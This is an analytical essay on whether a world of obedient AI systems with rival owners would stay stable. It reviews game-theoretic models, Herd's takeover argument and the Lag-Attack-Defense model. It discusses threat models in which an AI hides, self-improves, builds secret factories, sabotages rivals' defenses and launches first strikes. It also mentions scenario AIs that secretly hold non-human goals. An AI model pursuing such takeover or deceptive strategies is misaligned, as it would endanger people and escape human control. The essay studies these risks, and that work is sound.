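# Whether a World of Many Aligned AI Systems Serving Rival Owners Would Be Stable

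## What a world of many obedient AI systems with rival owners would be

Most research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is about the alignment problem, which is how to build powerful systems that do what their makers want. A smaller literature is about what would happen if people solved this problem while several rival firms and states each held a powerful system. Writers on the subject call such a world multipolar, and they disagree about whether it would last.

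Suppose there are five owners: two American companies, one Chinese company and two governments. Each has an AI that is more capable than any human engineer, general or adviser and does what its owner tells it. No court, treaty body or other power has authority over the five. Would they settle into a lasting balance, or drift toward arms racing, broken agreements and war? Suppose also that one of them is a reckless actor, an owner willing to run risks of catastrophe that the other four would refuse. Could the four stop or deter it?

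### What alignment settles

The usual definition of alignment comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name intent alignment. The operator is the AI's principal, the person, firm or state whose wishes the system serves. "Aligned" without further qualification means intent-aligned.

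The definition concerns only motives. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. If the assistant buys apples thinking H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the assistant is aligned but mistaken. An aligned assistant can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These errors are more serious in a world with five owners. If an aligned AI mistakes a rival's military exercise for the start of an attack, its owner may go to war because of it.

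Alignment removes the conflict between an AI and its owner, but not the conflict between owners. If two governments claim the same island, each government's obedient AI will help it press its claim. Alignment also does not settle what the owner wants when the owner is a company with a divided board or a state with an election next year. Christiano finds "what H wants" even harder to define than "trying".

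A value-aligned AI, by contrast, pursues what is good for people at large, even against its owner's orders. If a minister orders an intent-aligned AI to plan a surprise attack on a rival's data centers, it may warn the minister about the likely costs, but it plans the attack if the minister insists. A value-aligned AI refuses if it judges that the attack would do more harm than good. Five value-aligned AIs that agreed about what is good would have little to fight over, whatever their owners wanted.

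*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) gives two reasons to expect obedient AI before value-aligned AI. The people in charge of AI projects, almost by definition, like their own values somewhat better than the average of humanity's, and an AI that follows instructions looks easier to build than one that grasps what is good. A reader who replied to Herd added that anyone with a copy of an openly published value-aligned model can retrain it to obey, with little loss of ability. These arguments don't prove that value alignment will fail, but they are a reason to study obedient AI separately.

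### One power or several

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) draws the field's basic contrast, between such unipolar outcomes and multipolar ones, which Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 17*, defines as situations where no single agent takes over the world. Grace notes that predicting a multipolar world also requires information about how the agents will deal with one another.

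Whether a world is unipolar or multipolar depends on the number of independent decision-makers at the top, not the number of AI systems. If the five owners created a joint body with the power to enforce a treaty against any of them, the world would become unipolar, even if each owner kept its own AI and laws. Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and even a moral code, if its followers can enforce it on everyone.

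Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. His case against is that it concentrates all the risk in one place. Among many states, a badly run one loses people to emigration, falls behind its competitors or faces outside intervention, and these pressures limit the damage. A bad singleton would face none of them, because there would be no independent power outside it. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually.

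In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward the view that humanity would fare better with many superintelligent AIs than with one. They suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be humanity's advocates, and that minority can join coalitions, as small states do. But the AIs in this argument seek power for themselves. If every AI instead obeys an owner, the outcome depends on the owners' characters. Having many owners makes humanity less dependent on the decency of any one of them, but adds the risk that they fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the risk of conflict could reverse their verdict, since a long war between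 AIs may kill human bystanders.

### How one owner could get away from the rest

A multipolar world ends if one owner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. The entry adds that this advantage is relative, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

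Good historical examples are hard to find. Readers argued over two candidates in the discussion of Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One was the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice brought down large empires. Other readers answered that the Spaniards were also helped by smallpox, royal hostages and many local allies. The second was the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb, but a reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

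In the same discussion, Christiano said that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. AI investment has grown since then. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

The process that could most plausibly turn a modest lead into a decisive one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Some arithmetic shows why speed matters so much here. Suppose two owners follow the same exponential path and one is 13 weeks ahead. If capability (however one measures it) doubles every *d* weeks, the leader is always 2^(13/*d*) times as capable as the follower:

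| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage from a 13-week lead |
|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 1.2 times |
| 13 weeks | 2 times |
| 1 week | about 8,200 times |

A lead that is only a commercial nuisance to the follower when growth is slow could end the contest when growth is fast. In practice, growth may slow as chips, electricity or ideas run short, and then the follower catches up.

*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026, defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and states that the company had not reached it. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, but people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic also reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete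 on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. At the faster rate, a developer with a 13-week lead would have models that could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's could.

An owner that pulls ahead might attempt a pivotal act, which is a single decisive action, taken with powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. In Herd's example, an owner breaks into rival projects' software to sabotage them, then monitors the world so that no new project starts. This takes less than ruling the world, since an owner could block all rival AI projects and leave governments, markets and elections alone. But anyone able to block every rival project would also be well placed to try to rule the world.

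### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the debate about such a world uses a model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this example, two of the five owners, A and B, can each show restraint or defect. Defecting means breaking the restraint the others rely on, by attacking, racing ahead or cheating on an agreement. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

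| | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. Defecting gets A 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

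Better AI does not remove the dilemma, because an aligned adviser that read the payoff table correctly would recommend that its owner defect, and the rival's adviser would recommend the same. Changing the game's rules or payoffs can remove it.

One difference is repetition. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another, and that each owner responds to a defection by defecting in every later round. Lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*) to each owner. Defecting now yields 5 immediately and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is therefore at least as good as defecting when *w* is at least one half. But a first strike that destroys the victim leaves nobody to retaliate in a second round, so it matters that Herd describes the situation as a *non-iterated* prisoner's dilemma, with many players and more arriving.

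Suppose instead that attacks on a well-defended rival mostly fail, so that defecting against a restrained rival brings 2 rather than 5. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because 3 beats 2. Mutual defection is still one too, because an owner that holds back alone gets 0. In this game, which game theorists call a stag hunt, an owner should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. With five owners, holding back requires more trust. If one defector among the other four is enough to ruin an owner that holds back, the owner must think it more than 50 percent likely that all four will hold back. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs about 84 percent confidence in each, because 0.84 to the fourth power is roughly one half.

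A good deal of the disagreement over multipolar worlds is, underneath, disagreement over which of these games the owners would be playing.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Writers use "stable" to describe at least four different conditions of such a world.

Crisis stability holds when nobody gains by striking first, even in a confrontation. Arms-race stability holds when nobody gains much by building up faster than rivals. Persistence means that several powers continue to exist. Protection means that the interests of ordinary people stay safe, including people who own no AI.

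A frozen armed standoff can persist without crisis stability. Two governments might each be able to disable the other's AI and weapons by attacking first, and both might know it, yet neither attacks for decades, perhaps because their leaders are cautious or lucky. If the chance of a strike is 2 percent in any year, the chance of fifty years without one is about 36 percent, so a long peace is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

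A world can have crisis stability without arms-race stability, or the reverse. Suppose the five owners have secured their systems so well that no attack launched this year would succeed, but whoever leads in five years will be able to break through. Each owner then has a reason to build as fast as possible, though none has a reason to strike today. Now suppose two owners each have enough weapons to destroy the other several times over, but all of those weapons are easy to hit. Neither races, because more weapons would add nothing, but in a crisis each has a strong reason to fire before its weapons are destroyed.

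A peaceful cartel could satisfy every condition except protection. If the five owners divided the world's markets among themselves, attacks were hopeless, and further building brought no advantage, all five would continue indefinitely. *Superintelligence* describes what may happen to everyone else where machines that do human work are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strong. In Grace's summary, wages fall to about the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, and capital earns all of the income. People who own capital become very rich, and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. This could happen without violence, even if every AI is perfectly obedient.

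Protection could also continue without persistence, if one power took over and ruled well. Stability alone doesn't make an outcome good, since the forum essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists existential catastrophe as one of the three main types of stable outcome, along with unipolar and multipolar outcomes. According to *Paths to singleton*, a singleton is overwhelmingly likely to last once it exists, while a multipolar world may or may not last. A multipolar world needs more upkeep because its powers have to keep checking each other.

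### How close the world of late 2026 is

Parts of this world already exist. Segal names three private firms, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of AI innovation, and counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and trail the leading models by some months.

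The number of independent owners is less clear than the number of good models. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States holding about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China about 15 percent. He also treats the three firms as geopolitical actors. The five owners in the example had nobody above them. All three firms are American, and whether they answer to the US government is in dispute. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, even while US forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. The leading group may amount to one principal if the US government can direct what the American labs do with their systems, and otherwise contains at least three.

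The example differs most from the present in its generous assumption that every owner's AI does what its owner wants. The five owners would be supervising AIs more capable than themselves, and Anthropic describes a small version of that task, getting a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one, as an open problem. In an experiment the company published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents working on this problem closed 97 percent of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

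If rival owners each have obedient AI systems, some expect that owners with comparable AI will hold one another in check, since each can defend itself, punish an attack and join the others against an aggressor. Others, including Herd, fear that sooner or later some owner will tell its AI to hide, improve itself and take over, because whoever moves first will probably win.

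## Whether the first to strike would win

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a world of obedient AIs with many owners would probably end in a takeover. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. The first AGIs follow their owners' orders.
2. No owner uses its AGI to stop everyone else from building one.
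3. AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement therefore spread to more and more owners.
4. Sooner or later, one owner tells its AGI to hide, improve itself and take over.
5. The first owner to do this probably wins.

If all five are true, people could solve alignment and still end up dead, or ruled by whoever attacked first.

The first owner of an AGI might not stop its rivals. Herd expects fairly slow progress, so the first AGIs will be too weak to do so without serious risk. The hacking and monitoring that Herd has in mind could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge may lack the nerve to try. A reader added that AI companies would probably regard blocking their competitors as risky, illegal and none of their business.

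Herd's argument that one of many AGIs could enable a takeover depends on that AGI being able to prepare in secret. Better AI may make computer networks easier to defend, but Herd thinks an attacker could bypass them. The attacker's AGI could build robot-run factories out of sight, underground or far from Earth if necessary, to make more hardware and improve itself. It would keep developing weapons until it had one that worked without killing more people than its owner could accept. Herd's examples range from missile strikes on rival data centers to deepfakes that trick governments into launching nuclear weapons. Rivals would have to stop an attack they had never seen before, and Herd thinks a surprise explosion is much easier to cause than to prevent.

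Herd allows some exceptions. If there are only a few owners and they want similar things, they could act together to stop all further projects. They could also have their AGIs monitor the world, perhaps with encryption that protects most people's privacy, though Herd doesn't know whether that is possible. The nuclear powers have survived a similar standoff so far, but there are only nine of them. After discussion with readers, Herd concluded that a handful of AGIs under a few governments might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely, unless the AGIs found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

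Herd mainly hopes for a moratorium. In this scenario, the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would see the danger, forbid any further AGI projects, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments' support. But a group of governments that could enforce such a ban on everyone would amount to a single power, so the moratorium would end the multipolar world rather than stabilize it.

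### A contradiction between two premises

A reader objected that Herd cannot hold both that a first strike would win and that owners would find a pivotal act too difficult. If one of five owners attacks, winning for good requires it to disable the other four and make sure that nobody builds a replacement. An action that does all this is a pivotal act, so a first strike can win only if a pivotal act is feasible. If a pivotal act is too difficult, an owner can strike first, destroy every rival it has, and still lose its position to the next AGI that someone builds.

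Herd accepted the logic and revised the claim to say that a pivotal act can succeed and still be very difficult, and that in a world of slow progress it would tend to be bloody and dangerous. Owners who could carry it out might therefore put it off. By the time somebody acts, it may be bloodier still, and the person who acts may be the worst of the owners.

This answer removes the contradiction, but it changes what holds the owners back. In the original argument, every owner was restrained because none of them could stop its rivals. In the revised one, they could, and only those who mind the deaths would hold back. The revised argument therefore depends much more on who the owners are. Five cautious governments might refrain for a very long time, but five hundred owners of all kinds probably would not, which is why Herd puts so much weight on the number of owners.

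The premises can also be made consistent by applying them to different times. Perhaps no early AGI could stop all the others, but after years of self-improvement a later one could. Then there must be a first moment when some owner is able to win. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. If so, whoever was leading would probably take over soon after it became possible. Herd's conclusion would still hold, but without the long period Herd describes, in which AGIs spread to more and more owners who could each win but hold back.

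The objection must also account for pivotal acts, which require less than ruling the world. An owner who could not rule the world might still be able to keep rivals from building AGI for ten years, and could use that time to prepare something more permanent.

None of these repairs supports the claim that the first to strike would probably win. Herd lists attacks that a superintelligence might think of, but doesn't estimate the chance that any of them would disable every rival at once. And if one owner can hide factories underground, the other four can too, so an attacker can never be sure that it has destroyed everything its rivals could use to hit back.

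The remaining argument is conditional. If some attack would disable all of an owner's rivals but cause terrible losses, and the number of owners able to carry it out keeps growing, then one of them will probably accept those losses and attack eventually. Taking the argument further requires specifying when an attack would succeed.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who prefer a world of many AIs to a world of one, built a model to find out which is more likely. They call it the Lag-Attack-Defense model. One AGI, the leader, gets started before another, the follower. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower sets up a defense as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a target that has no defense yet, and fails against a target that has one. The result depends on four lengths of time:

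- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence to the moment when it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- Lag time (LT) is the leader's head start, measured from the beginning of its takeoff to the beginning of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and set up a defense.

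Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader attacks at time TT + AT. The follower starts later by LT, so its defense is ready at time LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Subtracting TT from both sides leaves:

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out because the model assumes it is the same for both AGIs. Whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years, the follower finishes it LT after the leader does. If the follower could get through takeoff 20 days faster than the leader, perhaps by copying the leader's methods, that would have the same effect as cutting LT by 20 days.

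The inequality is difficult for the follower to satisfy. If a defense takes as long to prepare as an attack, the follower loses with any lag at all. If the lag is longer than the attack time, no defense is quick enough, because the attack arrives before the follower has finished its takeoff. Even when the lag and the defense time are each shorter than the attack time, their sum may be longer. One of the paper's examples has an attack time of 100, a defense time of 50 and a lag of 51. If these are days, the follower's defense is ready on day 101, one day after the attack.

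Nobody knows the real durations, so the model has to work with probabilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each duration as normally distributed (following a bell curve), with a mean and a standard deviation, and compute the chance that the leader wins. They give two cases:

| | Lag time | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | mean 60, SD 3 | mean 6, SD 1 | mean 3, SD 1 | almost 1 |
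| Short lag, slow attack | mean 15, SD 3 | mean 30, SD 3 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 0.003 |

Readers can reproduce these figures from the leader's margin, LT + DT − AT. The leader wins when the margin is above zero. If the three durations are independent, the margin is also normally distributed. Its mean is the mean of LT plus the mean of DT minus the mean of AT, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the three variances.

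With the long lag, the mean margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57, and the standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the leader is practically certain to win. With the short lag, the mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and the standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about three times in a thousand.

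These probabilities are extreme because the standard deviations are so small. Few people would claim to know the lag between two AGI projects to within three days. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time in the second case are 10 days instead of 3, the leader's chance rises from 0.3 percent to about 20 percent. The result is also very sensitive to the mean lag. With the paper's original standard deviations, raising the mean lag from 15 days to 27 gives the leader a 50 percent chance, and raising it to 33 gives the leader a 92 percent chance.

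Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a rougher method that doesn't require bell curves. They imagine someone who is confident that the lag will be months while attack and defense will take days, and who assigns a probability to each of the six possible orderings of the three durations. The leader wins in every ordering where the lag or the defense time exceeds the attack time, and the probabilities of these orderings add up to 92 percent. The leader's true chance of winning may be higher, since the leader also wins some of the remaining cases, like the one decided by a single day.

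The paper appears to exist only as a draft, and its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. It is still useful because it replaces the vague question of who would win with a question about three durations.

### What the model leaves out

The simple model assumes that once the follower has completed a defense, no attack succeeds, however capable the attacker has become. This large assumption explains why the model's conclusion about the importance of takeoff differs from Bostrom's.

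Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead over its rival. Each project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI itself drives most further improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is then superintelligent in month 12, while the follower's AI doesn't start driving most of its own improvement until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of the capability growth curve makes no difference, because only the times count. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say the shape would matter if the chance of victory depended on how capable the two sides were, and they leave open which assumption is better. Bostrom's seems closer to the truth for an attacker that is still improving, because a defense that stops it now may fail once it is much more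 capable.

The model also has only one round and no bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend leaving out bargaining by arguing that the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway, a problem that also arises between human governments. The simple version has only two sides, each of which knows whether it is ahead and acts automatically. They later relax these last three assumptions, and that part of the paper is the most relevant to AIs that obey their owners.

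### What changes when an owner decides

The AIs in the model seek power for themselves, whereas an AI that follows orders attacks only if somebody tells it to. So if AT < LT + DT, an owner has the opportunity to launch a winning attack but may decide not to.

Even an owner that wants to attack needs time to decide, and that time counts as part of the attack time. In the case with the long lag, the leader could attack after 6 days and the follower would be defended after 63, so a government that took two months to decide would miss its chance. Deciding would delay defense less, since few governments would need two months to approve a security patch.

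To model the decision itself, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the leader compare three outcomes: an attack that succeeds, an attack that fails, and no attack. Call their values V, F and N, and let *p* be the leader's estimate of its chance of success. Attacking is better when

*p*V + (1 − *p*)F > N

which rearranges to

*p* > (N − F) / (V − F)

The right-hand side is the confidence in success an attacker needs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a power-seeking AI would need very little, because it would value victory far above the other outcomes and would find a failed attack only somewhat worse than not attacking. If failing were no worse than not attacking, any chance of success would be enough. They conclude that a potential attacker will almost always strike unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

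A human owner may see the same three outcomes very differently. The values in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Who decides | Victory (V) | No attack (N) | Failed attack (F) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power-seeking AI | 100 | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| A cautious owner | 70 | 60 | −100 | 94% |
| A cautious owner who fears a later attack | 70 | 20 | −100 | 71% |

The cautious owner needs to be 94 percent sure of success before it attacks. It gains little from victory, because it was already doing well and dislikes the bloodshed, and it has a great deal to lose if an attack on a nuclear-armed rival fails. An owner that would rather live in peace than win would not attack even if success were certain.

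In the last row, the same owner thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will later overtake and destroy it. Doing nothing is then worth three quarters of 60 plus one quarter of −100, which is 20, and the confidence in victory it needs before attacking falls to 71 percent. Even an owner with no wish to rule might attack out of fear. If it valued victory at 50 and peace at 60, it would still attack under the same threat once it was 80 percent sure of winning.

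So obedient AI makes the world safer than the simple model suggests if the owners are cautious and do not fear each other much. If they are ambitious, or expect a rival to strike later, the simple model's result holds. Herd's argument reached a similar conclusion, since it too depended on what the owners were willing to do.

### When either side can attack

In a further version of the model, the leader can defend and the follower can attack. The follower's attack comes at LT + TT + AT and the leader's defense is ready at TT + DT, so the follower wins only if LT + AT < DT, meaning its attack must be faster than the leader's defense by more than the lag. In the short-lag case, the follower would need 45 days and the leader's defense would take 3, so the follower would lose.

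Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a leader with this choice would still attack, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defense. That might be true of two AIs that can only block each other, but it is hard to believe of two countries. A country that tries and fails to disable another may face a war it started, which is worse than the hostile neighbor it may face after repelling an attack.

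Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive to everyone. In one example from the paper, an AGI is certain that the gap is six months but only 50 percent sure that it is ahead. If its attack would succeed when it is ahead and fail when it is behind, the attack has a 50 percent chance of success, far below what the cautious owner in the table would require. The AGI also has more reason to build defenses, because it may be the target.

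A first strike is less likely to win when there are more owners. To rule alone, the attacker has to beat each rival before that rival's defense is ready, and it must divide its resources among the attacks. If it has a 90 percent chance of beating each of four rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all four is about 66 percent.

The chances might not be independent, though. If all four rivals run the same software, one flaw could expose them all at once, and the attacker's chance of success would stay close to 90 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in AIs that are vulnerable in different ways. They also suggest that developers could find and fix weaknesses before their AGIs exist, so that each AGI starts with some defenses in place.

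This is compatible with Herd's claim that each additional owner adds to the danger, because the two concern different dangers. More rivals make it harder for any one attacker to disable everyone, but they also make it more likely that somebody will try, and a failed attempt might still kill a large part of the world's population.

### How long real leads are

Public evidence suggests that leads in AI are measured in months. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes the American lead over China as fragile, with China's top models only months behind. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the top model among users of Cursor, a popular programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, and no lab led for long. A batch of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American models at about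 a tenth of the price.

This evidence is more informative about the market for AI than about a possible first strike. Programmers may switch models because of price or speed, and a gap of a few percent on a benchmark could represent a month of work or a year. Public comparisons also leave out systems that developers keep private, and an owner planning an attack would have good reason to keep its best system secret. The gaps between published models are therefore best treated as a lower limit on the gaps that could matter.

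For less wealthy owners, the lag is longer but still not enormous. Asia Society reports that small versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. If that pattern held for AGI, any capability the leaders had would reach a very large number of people about a year later. That would support Herd's premise that such systems spread, but whether AGI could be made small enough to run on a phone so quickly is far from certain.

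A lead of the same number of months also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. The research organization METR has found that the length of tasks AI models can complete alone now doubles about every four months, instead of every seven. At the faster rate, an owner six months ahead has AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's AI can, up from 1.8 times at the slower rate.

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the lag is six months at either rate of progress. Faster progress helps the leader by letting it do more in those months, which shortens its attack time. Equally good AI would shorten the follower's defense time too, but the follower gets that AI six months late. With a six-month lag, the leader wins whenever it can prepare an attack in less than six months. The six-day attack time in the paper's first case would make almost every reported lead decisive, so the important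 question is whether an attack could be that quick.

### From better AI to power

The owner of the best AI would not necessarily be able to disable every rival. The owner would first have to turn the AI's abilities into weapons, money or influence, and people disagree about how quickly and completely this would happen.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* essay series on the race to AGI, is at one end of the debate. It predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, which a US-led coalition won with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. That war shows how one-sided fighting can be between armies a generation apart, but the coalition had already built its aircraft and missiles and trained their crews. Even if an AI could design weapons decades more advanced in an afternoon,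 its owner would have to rely on its existing forces until the new weapons were built and ready to use.

Weisiger (2025), a scholar of international security, is more skeptical. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, he expects AGI to bring military advantages to the nation that develops it. But he thinks these advantages are easy to overstate, their exact nature is uncertain, and the benefit of being first is smaller than it looks.

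*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, also holds that AGI does not automatically bring dominance. It sets out mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose geopolitical power as AGI arrives. On this view, a country could build AGI first and still lose influence.

One possible reason is slow adoption. Asia Society argues that as good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes from whoever builds the best model to whoever makes the best use of AI across the economy. A country with the second-best AI in every factory might then be stronger than one with the best AI in a few laboratories. This argument is strong for today's AI, when the available models are similar. It would be much weaker if an AI could plan and run the factories itself.

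An economic lead may also last or fade. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, from the US research organization RAND, contrasts two views. In the first, rivals invest, imitate and shift their resources, so an early lead in AGI erodes, as early leads usually have. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader entrench itself and permanently limit its rival's ability to compete. The paper offers a model for telling the two situations apart.

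A companion article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns that the model covers only two blocs and traces gaps in income, not military power. The model therefore can't show who would win a first strike. But it does raise the possibility that the economic gap between rivals might keep widening even if AI never improves explosively and their AI systems are becoming equally capable. A multipolar world could then end slowly rather than through a sudden attack, with one owner becoming so rich that the others can no longer resist it.

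Each of these obstacles adds to the attack time of a first strike. If an owner needs a year to build the weapons its AI has designed, the attack time is more than a year, however quickly the AI planned the strike.

### Whether six months is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who both study how fast AI may transform the world, disagreed in July 2025 about whether the first to strike would win. Their disagreement arose from *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds superintelligent AIs that secretly do not share human goals. In the scenario's darker ending, the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that in *AI 2027* only the attacker benefits from very fast technological progress. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields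 with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could block any particular method of attack if it prepared in time. But he thought a follower six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy that the weaker one had missed, or find a way to sabotage its countermeasures. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the front. Even then, he doubted that any of them would have aligned AI, because he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

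Davidson answered that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, and that an AI takeover would too. Because of this, he thought being six months behind seemed fine.

They disagreed about a leader whose AI had escaped human control. In a world where every owner has obedient AI, Kokotajlo's worry about the burden of alignment matters less, since all the owners have already borne it. His worry about the six months remains, because an ambitious owner could order the same attack that a disloyal AI would launch on its own.

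Davidson's point is about attack time, but in the model the outcome also depends on defense time, and slow construction delays the defender as well. The inequality can be rewritten as AT − DT > LT, so the follower survives when its defense is quicker to prepare than the attack by more than the lag. If an attack takes 36 months and a defense takes 24, the difference is 12 months, and a follower that is six months behind is safe. If both take 36 months, the same follower loses.

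Suppose that attack and defense both take *k* times as long because steel, chips and workers are scarce. The follower then survives if *k*(AT − DT) > LT. In the example where the follower lost by one day, an attack took 100 days, a defense 50, and the lag was 51. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that if scarcity lengthens both times by half, to 150 and 75 days, the difference becomes 75 days and the follower survives. But if the defense took 100 days and the attack 50, the difference would be negative at every value of *k*, and slower construction would only leave the follower exposed for longer.

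Davidson is right that slow physical production can make a six-month lead unimportant, provided that defending takes less time than attacking. Kokotajlo's replies give reasons to doubt that it would. A leader could lengthen the defense time by sabotaging its rival's countermeasures. It could also attack within something like weeks, while the follower is still waiting for its air filters, by hacking into existing weapons and factories instead of building its own.

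## Attack and defense when both sides have AI

An owner that can defend itself cheaply has less to fear from a rival's head start. If one billion dollars of preparation would stop a ten-billion-dollar attack, the owner can prepare long before it knows who its enemies are, and can keep several defenses running in case one fails. Scholars of war compare these two costs using the offense-defense balance, which *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1, which favors defense, whereas a balance of 1:2 would favor offense.

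Owners of powerful AI might fight over chips or networks rather than territory. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) extend the idea of an offense-defense balance to any kind of attack. They often prefer to say "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance, because each one is specific to an attacker, a defender and an aim.

The balance between attack and defense can depend heavily on the attacker's aim. Suppose B has one heavily guarded data center, and knocking it out would cost A three times what B spends on guarding it. B's power grid has thousands of exposed substations, so knocking out the grid would cost A only as much as protecting it would cost B. If B spends its whole security budget on the data center, A may attack the grid instead.

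Following Glaser and Kaufmann, Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish this cost ratio from the advantage of moving first. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a finished defense always works, but the leader can still win by attacking before the follower has one. A first strike could therefore be tempting even when defense is cheap.

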